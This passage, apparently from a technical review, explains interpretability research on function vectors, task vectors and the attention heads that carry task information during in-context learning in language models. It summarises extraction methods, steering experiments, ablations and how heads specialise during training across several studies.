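Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for this information in the attention heads, since only heads can carry it from the examples to the end of the prompt. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Collect 100 prompts for one task that the model answers correctly. Each has ten examples and a new input. Average each head's output at the last token over these prompts.
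2. Make a second set of prompts in which the examples' answers are shuffled, so that inputs and answers no longer match.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output at the last token with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Do this for every head, average the result over many prompts and tasks, and rank the heads.
5. Add up the top heads' averages for the task of interest.

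Write a_h(p) for the output of head h at the last token of prompt p, p̃ for a shuffled prompt, y for the right answer and A for the set of top heads. Then:

`ā_h(t) = average of a_h(p) over the prompts p for task t`

`score(h) = average over tasks t and prompts p̃ of [ P(y | p̃, with a_h set to ā_h(t)) − P(y | p̃) ]`

`v_t = Σ_{h in A} ā_h(t)`

The function vector for task t is v_t. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) calls the second quantity the FV score, and uses the term "FV heads" for the heads that encode and transport function vectors. The set A is the same for every task, but the averages differ, so each task has its own vector.

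In the antonym task, a prompt might pair "big" with "small" and "hot" with "cold", then end with "fast", so the right answer is "slow". Each prompt ends with a different word, so averaging a head's output over 100 prompts removes most of what is specific to "slow" and keeps what the prompts have in common. A shuffled prompt might pair "big" with "cold" and "hot" with "small". If the model gives "slow" a probability of 0.10 on the shuffled prompt, and inserting one head's antonym average raises this to 0.12, the head's effect on that prompt is 0.02. These values are invented but realistic. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) reports typical scores of 0.014 to 0.026 for the top 20 heads in four Llama models.

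In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues calculated the scores from 18 tasks and kept 10 of the 448 heads, because adding more brought little gain on most tasks. These ten are mostly in the early-middle layers and attend mainly to the answers in the examples. Their attention pattern resembles that of induction heads, though not all keep it on other repeated text.

To use the vector, the researchers gave the model a single new word with no examples, and added the vector to the residual stream at the last token after layer 9, about a third of the way through the model:

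`stream → stream + v_antonym`

The prompt no longer contains any request for an opposite, but GPT-J produced the correct one for 48.2% of the test words. Averaging the whole residual stream over the antonym prompts and adding that average at layer 12 instead gave only 24.3%.

Shuffling the answers breaks their pairing with the inputs but keeps the prompt's words and layout, so a head that only registers the layout should get a low score. But the score measures only how a head's output affects the answer. The averaged outputs still contain anything the prompts share, including their format.

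### Accuracy across models and tasks

Todd and colleagues reported detailed results for six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector | No examples | No examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
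| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

These figures include only inputs that the model answers correctly when given ten correct examples, so they measure how much of its existing ability the vector restores. Without this filter, the vectors' effects in GPT-J were nearly the same. Shuffled examples are the easier test because they still show what kind of answer to give. For instance, ten countries paired with the wrong capitals show that the answer should be a capital. The last two columns are therefore better evidence that the vector encodes the task.

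On 34 further tasks with no examples in the prompt, accuracy with the vector averaged 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2. But in GPT-J, the vectors had little effect on finding synonyms, judging sentiment, naming an athlete's sport or changing a first letter to lower case.

The vectors also worked in prompts with different labels and separators from their source. Across 20 such templates, they raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples from 6.2% to 40.0%, though it varied widely. They worked in ordinary sentences too. GPT-J normally completes 'The word "limitless", means' with "without limits", but with the antonym vector it wrote "finite". Across five such sentence frames, the vector raised the share of completions containing the right antonym from under 3% to between 46% and 68%. The French vector reached 19–51%, and sometimes the model went on writing in French after translating the word,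 so the vector had evidently captured more than the one-word translations in the examples.

### More than a list of likely answers

A function vector might work simply by raising the logits of suitable words, such as all capital cities. Decoding the vectors with the unembedding matrix gives this idea some support. The vector for capitals decodes to "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the one for past tenses decodes mostly to past-tense verbs. But the antonym vector decodes to words about opposition, such as "counterpart" and "negate", and the French vector decodes to nonsense.

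Todd and colleagues tested whether the decoded words explain a function vector's effect by constructing other vectors that decode to the same words with the same probabilities. For antonyms, a vector that matched the top 100 words scored 4.8% accuracy without examples, and one that matched all 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary scored 39.6%, compared with 48.2% for the original. For capitals, the 100-word match scored 58.1% and the full match 29.0%, compared with 83.2% for the original. The decoded words therefore account for part of the effect, but the vector also contains something that can't be read from them.

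Nor can the vector be a fixed step from each word's embedding to its answer. If adding v to "big" gave "small", and adding v to "small" gave "big", then adding v twice would lead back to the start:

`big + v + v = big,  so v = 0`

Adding the vector in the last layers has almost no effect, although it should still work there if it directly made certain output words more likely. This also suggests that the vector triggers a computation in the layers after the one where it is added, as Todd and colleagues conclude. Their explanation fits the results well, but they did not trace the computation.

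### Adding and subtracting tasks

If function vectors represent tasks in separable parts, it should be possible to build a new task from old ones. Take the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". One task is to copy the first country, another is to give the first country's capital, and a third is to copy the last country. Their vectors can be combined into one for the last country's capital, Paris:

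`v(last, capital) ≈ v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy)`

Todd and colleagues did this for eight tasks in GPT-J. The table compares accuracy with ten examples in the prompt, with a vector extracted from such examples, and with the combined vector. It covers all test inputs, including those the model gets wrong.

| Task on the last item of a list | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Combined vector |
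|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise the first letter | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Capitalise the word | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Give the capital city | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Name a product's company | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Put a verb in the past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Form a plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Give the opposite | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Translate into French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The combined vector outperformed the extracted one on every task except translation, and on three tasks it also outperformed the examples. But four of the eight combinations scored below 0.30, including two for tasks that the model performs well from examples. Todd and colleagues suggest that the successes depend on separate mechanisms for selecting a word and for transforming it. Function vectors can thus be combined by arithmetic for some tasks of this type, but not in general.

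### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson independently found a similar signal in 2023 and called it a task vector. As Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) explain in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, a task vector comes directly from the residual stream, with no search for important heads. In a prompt such as "small → big, fast →", the researcher saves the stream at the last arrow in one layer, then uses it to replace the stream at the arrow in another prompt that has a query but no examples.

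A function vector contains only the outputs of selected heads, and researchers add it to the existing residual stream, whereas a task vector is the whole stream at one position and replaces what was there.

The whole-stream average that Todd and colleagues tried in GPT-J resembles a task vector. On prompts without examples, it reached 9.5% over the six tasks, compared with 57.5% for function vectors. But they added the average instead of substituting it, so these results don't fairly compare function vectors with Hendel and colleagues' method.

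### One task in different formats

Todd and colleagues varied the labels around the examples and the sentences that contained the query, but the same task can be presented in formats that differ much more. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) presented seven relations, such as antonyms and cause and effect, in three formats: the usual open-ended format in English, the same format in French or Spanish, and multiple choice, where the answer is a letter in brackets. They tested two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models, with 50 prompts for each relation and format.

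They selected FV heads by causal effect, as before, but averaged over all three formats. They also looked for heads whose output depends on the relation and not on the format. For each head, they calculated the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts. This is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They then compared these similarities with a table that contains 1 if two prompts share a relation, in whatever format, and 0 if they don't:

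`concept score(h) = rank correlation of cos( a_h(p_i), a_h(p_j) ) with [same relation], over all pairs i, j`

Adding up the outputs of the heads with the highest concept scores gives what they call a concept vector.

The two methods rank different heads highest. Their top five heads do not overlap in any of the four models, and their top 20 share at most four. The rankings are less distinct further down. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, the two top 100 lists share 28 heads, compared with about ten expected by chance.

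Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Opiełka and colleagues infer that these vectors encode something like "antonym in multiple-choice format" rather than "antonym". The low cosine similarity is weaker evidence for this than it seems. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors within one question format had an average similarity of 0.90, so most of each vector is common to the format. If this common part makes up 0.90 of the vector's squared length and is orthogonal between formats, only 0.10 is left for the relation, and the similarity across formats could not exceed 0.10 even if the relation part were identical.

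Steering the model gives clearer evidence. Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with three antonym pairs, then two English-to-French translations, then a query such as "salty". The model normally translates the query into French. They added antonym vectors from each format to see whether these would steer the model towards the antonym, "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability in Llama 3.1 70B, in percentage points.

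| Format the vector came from | With the function vector | With the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended, French | "su" (+31) and "dou" (+27), which begin French words for "sweet" | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector thus carries the language or layout of the prompts it was extracted from, along with the relation. But concept vectors from English prompts steered the model towards Spanish antonyms when the surrounding examples were in Spanish, so with these vectors the context determines the output language. Over all relations and models, concept vectors had more consistent effects across formats, but their effects were usually smaller than those of a function vector used in the format it was extracted from.

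A more serious limit is that concept vectors do almost nothing in a prompt without examples. They can strengthen a relation that the prompt already shows, but they can't introduce one. The researchers also multiplied both kinds of vector by 10 or 15 in these experiments, so a concept vector's steering effect does not show that the model relies on it at normal strength.

Another experiment suggests that FV heads carry some information from one format to another. Opiełka and colleagues took the average outputs of single heads on multiple-choice prompts and inserted them into corrupted open-ended English prompts. The best head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23. When the outputs came from French prompts instead, the increase was 0.41. Inserting outputs into multiple-choice prompts raised the probability by at most 0.02. The most effective heads were largely the usual FV heads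 and never the top concept heads. Function vectors therefore remain the better account of what makes the model perform a task, and they transfer between similar prompts, but they do not represent a task independently of how the prompt presents it.

### Instructions and examples

A prompt can also describe the task in words, as in "Map country names to their capitals", and give no examples. To extract function vectors from such prompts, Davidson and colleagues replaced the shuffled answers with text that did not describe the task but had about the same length and probability as the instruction. This text could be a string of unrelated tokens, part of a Wikipedia article or an instruction for another task. They then scored the heads on 50 tasks as before.

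The resulting vectors raised accuracy on prompts without examples or instructions from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The instruction-tuned Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters scored 83% and 85% with the instructions themselves in the prompt. The vectors therefore recover much but not all of the instructions' effect.

Models mostly use different heads for instructions and examples. When the top 20 heads for each were compared, seven were on both lists in the 3-billion-parameter models and four in the 8-billion-parameter models. Less than one would be expected by chance, so the mechanisms overlap somewhat. The effect was also spread more thinly over the heads for instructions. In these models, the top 20 heads for examples had average scores two to five times as high as the top 20 for instructions.

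The overlap between the heads used for instructions and those used for examples is asymmetric. Davidson and colleagues selected heads using one kind of prompt, then built vectors by averaging those heads' outputs over the other kind. The vectors usually worked better when the heads were selected with instructions and averaged over examples than the other way around. This suggests that following an instruction draws on heads that play a minor part in learning from examples, while the main heads for learning from examples contribute less to following instructions.

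Adding both vectors worked better than adding one in most cases, as expected if they carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger intervention. The difference between the heads is better evidence for separate mechanisms. However, Davidson and colleagues note that their methods could have missed a common representation.

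Instruction tuning seems to create much of the mechanism that turns instructions into function vectors. In the OLMo 2 models, vectors from examples worked at every stage of training, while vectors from instructions improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training. In several cases, though not in the Llama 3.2 models, a vector from a tuned model could steer its untuned version. Those untuned models can evidently carry out the task when given the right vector, even when they don't produce a good one from an instruction.

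### Heads whose output names the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found a signal that instructions and examples share. They applied the unembedding matrix to the outputs of individual heads and looked for words that describe the task. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, head 16.25 decodes to "cities" both for "The capital city of Japan is" and for "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". The second prompt doesn't contain the word "city" or "cities", so the head can't simply be copying it. For a question about which company makes a product, the same head decodes to "companies".

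The researchers call such components lexical task heads. A head qualifies if, in at least 10% of the prompts in a given style, one of its ten most likely words is on a list of descriptions of the task. Across 17 tasks, prompts with instructions and prompts with examples shared an average of 73% of these heads.

This does not contradict the small overlap that Davidson and colleagues found, because the two studies count different things. Davidson and colleagues ranked heads by their causal effect over all tasks. Yang and colleagues made a separate list for each task, based on the words a head's output resembles. They also used a fairly lenient criterion and considered only prompts that the model answered correctly.

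To test whether the heads affect the model's output, which overlap alone doesn't show, the researchers inserted the heads' average outputs into prompts that gave only the query, such as "Japan:". Averages from instructions and from examples had similar effects. Averages from a related task, naming Japan's currency, did not make the model name the capital, even though the two tasks share some of these heads. The lexical task heads restored between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so they contribute, but for some tasks the model must rely mostly on something else.

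These heads may also explain why one wording of a prompt works and another fails. Prompts that led to right answers activated more of the heads, and more strongly, than prompts that led to wrong ones. Yang and colleagues corrected some of the wrong answers by strengthening the heads. A misleading example can also activate the wrong task. After "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea", the model had to name the maker of the Bluesmobile, a car from a film. It answered "America" instead of "Dodge", because North Korea, the missile's maker, is also a country.

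Yang and colleagues consider these heads distinct from those behind function vectors. The distinction may not be sharp, since the antonym vector from GPT-J also decodes to words about opposition. A model could well carry both a shared description of the task and signals that depend on how the prompt presents it. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how individual examples contribute to those signals.

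### Negation

Most function-vector tasks need only a word or two as the answer and little grammar. Yanaka and Yamamoto chose a harder case, in which the model must work out what a negation applies to. In "I do not call customer service often", the negation word is "not", and its scope, the part of the sentence it affects, runs to "often". They gave GPT-J and Qwen3-4B ten examples of each task and compared their accuracy, in percent, with that of a simple baseline:

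| Task | GPT-J | Qwen3-4B | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the opposite of a word | 64.5 | 65.1 | |
| Find the negation word | 62.0 | 64.3 | 64.7 |
| Copy out the scope | 56.9 | 76.0 | 55.7 |
| Put brackets around the scope | 22.6 | 69.8 | 55.7 |
| Give the last word of the scope | 24.5 | 32.6 | 56.9 |
| Label each token as inside or outside the scope | 0.0 | 0.0 | 55.7 |

They then extracted vectors and tested them without examples, using only sentences the model had answered correctly when given examples. They left out the labelling task because neither model could do it. Accuracy reached about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B for finding the negation word, but ranged from 0% to 50% for the tasks about scope.

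The success on negation words is weak evidence that the models understand negation. The answer was always "not", "no" or "n't", so a vector that only raised the logits of these three would do well. The simple baseline also matched both models.

Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the results on scope may be poor because the method has difficulty with outputs of several tokens, or because the models don't infer the idea of scope from the examples. Length can't be the only problem, since the vectors also barely helped with giving the last word, which requires only a short answer. But the models were bad at that task even when given examples, so there may have been little for a vector to capture. Copying out the scope is a better test for Qwen3-4B, which did it well from examples, but the function vector restored at most half of that performance.

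Task vectors worked better than function vectors on scope in both models, particularly in later layers. The examples may therefore leave usable information in the residual stream that the selected heads' outputs do not contain. Alternatively, task vectors may have an advantage only because they overwrite the stream, which removes whatever the model has already computed for the wrong task. Yanaka and Yamamoto did not separate these explanations.

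## How examples add up to a function vector, and the heads that oppose it

Researchers extract a function vector by averaging over many prompts, but a model has to form its task signal from the few examples in a single prompt. Those examples are not equally useful, because one may identify the task while another fits two tasks. Some heads also oppose the answer that the examples support.

### Two stages

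In the simplest account, each example produces its own record of the task, and FV heads collect these records at the end of the prompt. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) tested this account in Gemma 2 2B on five tasks: copying a word, capitalising it, putting a verb in the past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport. The researchers cut chosen connections between positions in the prompt by replacing the keys and values that the later position reads from the earlier one with those from a prompt of random words in the same layout. They did this in every head and layer, while other positions still read the originals.

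Their smallest circuit kept only the connections from each example's input to its output, from each output to the last token, and from the query word to the last token, so no example could influence another. This circuit kept at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on capitalisation and capitals. Adding connections between examples, mostly from one input or output to the next, raised the figure to at least 90% on all five tasks when the prompt had ten examples.

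Bakalova and colleagues therefore describe two stages. In contextualisation, mostly in the lower half of the layers, earlier examples change the representations of later ones. In aggregation, mostly in the middle and upper layers, the last token gathers information from the examples' outputs. The FV heads mainly take part in aggregation.

The researchers tested what information these connections carry by supplying them with activations from other prompts. The model stayed accurate when the last token read from different examples of the same task, so aggregation carries the task and not the particular words. When the last token read from mismatched pairs, such as France and London, the model failed on four tasks. It still did well on matching athletes to sports, probably because the types of the two words are enough to identify that task. The connections between examples mainly carry such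 types, for instance that the outputs are capital cities.

The attention used in aggregation also differs from an induction head's because it does not depend on the particular query word. Replacing its queries or keys with those from other valid prompts had almost no effect on accuracy.

Contextualisation matters most when examples are ambiguous. The pair "put → put" fits both past tense and copying, because the verb doesn't change. On past tenses, the circuit without connections between examples scored 93% with ordinary prompts but 56% when seven of the ten examples were ambiguous. The full model scored 95% on those ambiguous prompts. A further test replaced what the last token read from the three clear examples with activations from a prompt that had only clear examples. Accuracy fell sharply, although the new activations came from the right task. Doing the same at the ambiguous examples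 had little effect. The clear examples' representations must therefore change when ambiguous ones are present. Because the test replaced keys and values together, it doesn't show whether clear examples then attract more attention or supply a stronger signal.

### A weighted sum of one-example vectors

In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang and colleagues separated these possibilities, after first measuring how the examples combine. They defined the function vector of a single prompt as the sum of the FV heads' outputs at its last token. To isolate example i, they masked attention so that the last token could attend only to that example and the query word. The FV heads' outputs under this mask gave a one-example vector v_i. The researchers then fitted the full vector as a weighted sum:

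`v ≈ w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + … + w_n v_n`

Each weight is assigned to a position in the prompt, and the same weights had to fit a whole batch of prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, the mean cosine similarity between the weighted sum and the real vector was at least 0.925, and the mean R² (the share of variation the sum explains) was at least 0.875. Adding the weighted sum to prompts without examples also recovered most of the real vector's effect.

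This follows partly from how attention works, since a single head's output is a weighted sum. But the attention weights differ between heads and prompts, and masking the other examples can change the last token's queries in later layers, so one fixed set of weights might not have worked.

As a control, Wang and colleagues used one-example vectors from other prompts for the same task. The cosine similarity was still often 0.80 to 0.85 and R² 0.70 to 0.80, so most of the fit comes from what all prompts for a task have in common. The fit was also weaker in some 20-example prompts, with an R² of 0.69 for capitals in Gemma 2 9B, but even there the reconstructed vector induced the task as well as the real one.

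### Two ambiguous examples and one clear one

In the prompt "let → let, make → made, put → put, swim →", only the middle example rules out copying. Suppose this clear example's vector contributes 1 to past tense and 0 to copying, while each ambiguous example's vector contributes 0.1 to past tense and 0.9 to copying. The FV heads give the ambiguous examples an attention score of 0. The table shows what happens as the clear example's score rises (all values are invented).

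| Score of "make → made" | Weight on "let" | Weight on "make" | Weight on "put" | Past tense | Copying | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.60 | swim |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.52 | swim |
| 1.1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.36 | swam |

The three one-example vectors are the same in every row. Only the weights change, and that is enough to change the answer.

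The middle row resembles a model without contextualisation. Wang and colleagues created such a model by blocking attention between the examples, and between them and the query word, while still letting the last token attend to everything. FV heads still tended to favour clear examples. This preference disappeared when the researchers gave ambiguous examples the keys of clear ones, so part of the preference is already in each example's own keys.

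The last row resembles the intact model. In past-tense prompts with three clear examples out of ten, contextualisation raised the clear examples' share of attention from 32% to 61%. An even split would give them 30%, so almost all of the preference here came from contextualisation. The fitted weights changed in the same direction. In prompts with two clear examples out of five, the clear examples' combined weight rose from 0.52 to 0.89, while the weight of the ambiguous last example fell from 0.35 to −0.01. A share of attention can't be negative, so the fitted weights must also reflect something besides attention.

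On ordinary tasks, where every example is clear, contextualisation instead reduced the FV heads' tendency to favour the most recent examples, spreading their attention more evenly in longer prompts.

The last token's query matters as well as the keys. Wang and colleagues took this query from prompts with either the examples or the query word replaced. On most ambiguous tasks, replacing the examples moved attention towards the ambiguous examples, while replacing the query word mainly reduced overall attention to the examples. This is another case of query composition. However, the query doesn't have to specify the exact task. Queries from prompts whose examples only repeated their inputs or outputs often worked about as well as the originals.

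### Which examples to read, and what they supply

To separate attention from content, Wang and colleagues extracted function vectors with every combination of contextualised and uncontextualised activations. Let F(a, b) be the accuracy when they add the resulting vector to prompts without examples. The first number is 1 if the queries and keys are contextualised and 0 if not, and the second does the same for the values. Each pathway's contribution is its average gain over the two states of the other:

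`gain from queries and keys = ½ [F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½ [F(1,1) − F(0,1)]`

`gain from values = ½ [F(0,1) − F(0,0)] + ½ [F(1,1) − F(1,0)]`

Suppose accuracy is 30% when neither the queries and keys nor the values are contextualised, 50% when only the queries and keys are, 35% when only the values are, and 60% when all of them are. The gain from contextualising the queries and keys is then 22.5 points and the gain from contextualising the values is 7.5, which add up to the total gain of 30.

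The researchers tested six Gemma and Llama models on 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task and prompt arrangement. Queries and keys contributed at least five points in 146 combinations, and values did so in 56. Values reached that level without queries and keys in only three, and contextualising them sometimes made the vector worse. On ordinary tasks, neither pathway reached five points in 48 of 90 combinations. Contextualisation therefore improves function vectors mainly by changing which examples the FV heads attend to. This result applies only to the extracted vectors, and other parts of the model could use the changed values in ways these vectors don't capture.

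Theoretical models of in-context learning often assume that attention favours the examples most similar to the query. Wang and colleagues instead propose a one-layer model that must decide between two tasks. They argue that any optimal solution that beats chance attends less to ambiguous examples whenever the prompt also has a clear one. The model is highly simplified, but its prediction fits what they observed.

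### Removing information the task does not need

The task signal arrives at a position where the residual stream may already favour other answers. Given "Donald Trump, label:" and no examples, a model may predict "President" when the intended label is "Male". Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning*, argue that examples help by removing information about unintended tasks. They tested the idea by training a filter on the stream h at the last token of prompts without examples:

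`h → h W_enc W_dec`

The first matrix reduces the stream to a few dimensions, and the second, W_dec, converts the result back to full size. Filters that kept as little as 0.7% of the dimensions raised classification accuracy from near zero to a useful level. In Llama 3.2 1B, retraining only W_dec made the model answer "A" and "B" instead of "positive" and "negative", with 84% accuracy, so the filter can add a new answer format to the stream as well as remove information.

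Cho and colleagues then found that in ordinary prompts with examples and no filter, more of the variation in the middle and later layers lay in the subspace that the trained filter preserves as the number of examples grew. They call a head a denoising head if ablating it lowers this share. One denoising head they examined in detail attended mainly to the query's own tokens. Denoising heads in general overlapped little with induction heads.

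Denoising heads matter most when the right label never appears among the examples, because the model then can't copy it. In Llama 3.2 1B, ablating these heads reduced accuracy on such prompts from 14.5% to 1.1%, while ablating random heads reduced it to 10.7%. Accuracy fell by a smaller proportion in two other models, from 21.7% to 7.5% in Llama 3 8B and from 48.7% to 37.5% in Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, although the search for denoising heads in these models had covered only some of the layers.

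Ablating anti-denoising heads brings the residual stream closer to the filter's subspace. These heads are defined by their effect on the stream's geometry, so they are a separate category from heads that lower the right answer's logit.

Information removal can't explain function vectors in general. Classification maps many inputs to a few labels, so the model can discard most of what distinguishes one input from another. A filter helped with naming people's professions, which many people share. But no filter improved on the unfiltered model at naming countries' capitals, a standard function-vector task. Each country has its own capital, so the task needs the detail that a filter would discard.

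A companion study, *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025), describes the same process geometrically. The model's choice between two labels depends on a single direction in the residual stream, the difference between their unembedding vectors. If positive and negative reviews form separate clusters along some other direction, the separation doesn't help the model choose. Llama 2 70B separated the classes almost as well without examples as with eight, but its accuracy differed by about 80 percentage points. The examples mainly helped later layers align the separation with the direction between the labels. Most of these layers kept label-related directions and filtered out unrelated ones, and the final layers partly reversed this.

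Zeroing the top 10% of previous-token heads cut accuracy from 81% to 33% and mainly reduced the separation. Zeroing the top 10% of induction heads cut accuracy to 2.5% and mainly reduced the alignment. The researchers identified induction heads by their attention to earlier labels, but FV heads often attend to the same places, so this ablation may also have removed some FV heads.

### Writers and cancellers

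The weighted sum describes the combined output of all the FV heads, so it could hide opposing effects among them. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, looked for such effects in Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. A prompt such as "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3," labels four pairs of numbers by a hidden rule, in this case A if the sum is above 7, and the model must label a fifth pair. One family of rules uses numerical comparisons like this one, and the other depends on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

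Heads received their roles in two steps:

1. Direct logit attribution produced a shortlist of 20 to 30 heads per setting. It combined heads whose contribution depended on the examples' labels with those that had the largest direct contributions of either sign.
2. Wang paired prompts that had the same query but different rules, and patched each head's direct contribution from the clean prompt into the other. Let R be the logit difference between the right and the wrong label. The head's effect is the fraction of the gap between the two prompts that the patch closes:

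`d = average of (R_patched − R_other) / (R_clean − R_other)`

For example, if R is 1 on the clean prompt and −1 on the other, a patch that moves it to −0.6 gives an effect of 0.2, and one that moves it to −1.3 gives −0.15. Heads with statistically reliable effects of at least 0.05 are "writers", and those with reliable effects of −0.05 or below are "cancellers". The six combinations of model and rule family gave 54 writer and 27 canceller assignments, with some heads counted twice because they appeared in both families.

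Wang then zero-ablated whole groups on 500 new prompts per setting. The table shows the change in average logit difference, in nats (the unit of natural logarithms), and the accuracy in percent.

| Rules and model | Shift without writers | Shift without cancellers | Shift without both | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy without cancellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6 | 61.4 |
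| Comparison, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6 | 60.0 |
| Comparison, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8 | 65.4 |
| Divisibility, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6 | 59.0 |
| Divisibility, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6 | 58.2 |
| Divisibility, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2 | 59.8 |

Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six settings. In the first row, removing all 14 heads at once left the logit difference unchanged.

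The gains in accuracy are weak evidence, because the intact models barely do the task. If every rule and every pair of numbers is equally likely, "no" is the right outcome about 61% of the time for comparisons and 71% for divisibility. A model that always gave the label for "no" would match or beat all the intact models. Some of the gains could come from a change in how often the model gives each label, rather than from better use of the rule.

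Mean ablation guards against this better because it keeps each head's average push towards one label. Mean-ablating cancellers still raised the logit difference in every setting, by 0.09 to 0.29, but the change in accuracy ranged from −0.2 to +7.4 points. Mean-ablating writers raised accuracy in all three divisibility settings, by up to 8.8 points. The evidence for opposing effects on the logit difference is therefore stronger than the evidence for harm to accuracy.

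It is also uncertain how many of these heads are FV heads in the usual sense. Todd and colleagues' procedure selects heads that raise the probability of the right answer, whereas Wang deliberately kept heads that strongly raise or lower it. Wang acknowledges that the two selections still need to be compared directly. The evidence comes from one author's study of two artificial tasks in small models.

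A head's role also depends on the task. The six cancellers from the first row still opposed the right answer when the task was naming capitals. On antonyms they supported it, since ablating them lowered its logit by 1.56. The effect of one of them, head 11.4, changed sign in the same way when it was ablated alone, but was only 0.07. The group's effect could include general damage from zeroing six heads, because the test didn't compare the right answer's logit with a rival's.

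### Cancellers and copy suppression

Like head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small, the copy-suppressing head, cancellers lower the right answer's score on a narrow task and have a different effect elsewhere, but it isn't established that they work the same way. In 23 of the 27 canceller assignments, an earlier layer contains a writer whose prediction the canceller could in principle read and suppress, but Wang did not test whether any canceller responds to such a writer.

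The attention patterns give mixed evidence on whether the cancellers are copy suppressors. A copy suppressor should attend to the label the model is about to predict, but cancellers give 9 to 17 percentage points less of their attention to the examples' labels than writers do, and more to punctuation. However, nearly all of head 11.4's negative contribution comes from the labels. When Wang shuffled the values among positions and kept the attention weights fixed, this head lost 82% of its negative contribution on the comparison rules and 52% on divisibility. This makes it the most plausible copy suppressor among the cancellers, although the shuffle shows only that its effect depends on what it reads, not that it suppresses the label it attends to.

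Head 10.7 also improves predictions on ordinary web text, so training would tend to preserve it. No comparable test exists for the cancellers. They could be useful on other text, or they could have been trained for other tasks and interfere with this one.

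## How attention heads specialise during training

Researchers found most of the heads described so far by studying fully trained models. Checkpoints saved during training can show when a head acquired its function and whether it had a different one before.

### The induction phase change

The best-known claim about when heads specialise comes from Olsson and colleagues, who followed 34 transformers through training. Early on, models with at least two layers (the minimum for an induction circuit) went through a short "phase change" in which induction heads formed and the models acquired most of their in-context learning ability. This change is visible as a bump in the training loss.

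Their measure of in-context learning compares the loss at two points in a text:

`in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50`

If the average loss is 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500 (invented values), the score is −0.4. A more negative score means the model uses the context better.

Induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves, but the two changes may only share a cause. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture to change when induction heads could form, and the improvement shifted too. They proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning even in large models, where the heads would match similar tokens as well as identical ones.

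### Two meanings of in-context learning

The term also has a narrower and more common meaning, performing a task from a few examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged this but preferred their measure because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* shows that the choice of measure changes the conclusion.

In that study, Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with FV heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters (seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B). They gave every head an induction score, based on its attention in repeated random sequences, and an FV score, based on its causal effect in prompts with examples. They took the top 2% of heads on each score. The two lists had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the scores are related, because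 in most models FV heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction scores, and induction heads ranked about as high for FV scores.

This correlation complicates ablation, because removing induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran each ablation in two ways. They first removed the heads that ranked highest on one score, from 1% to 20% of all heads. Then they did the same but spared any head in the top 2% on the other score. They used mean ablation and measured accuracy with ten-example prompts on 19 tasks that they had not used to find the FV heads.

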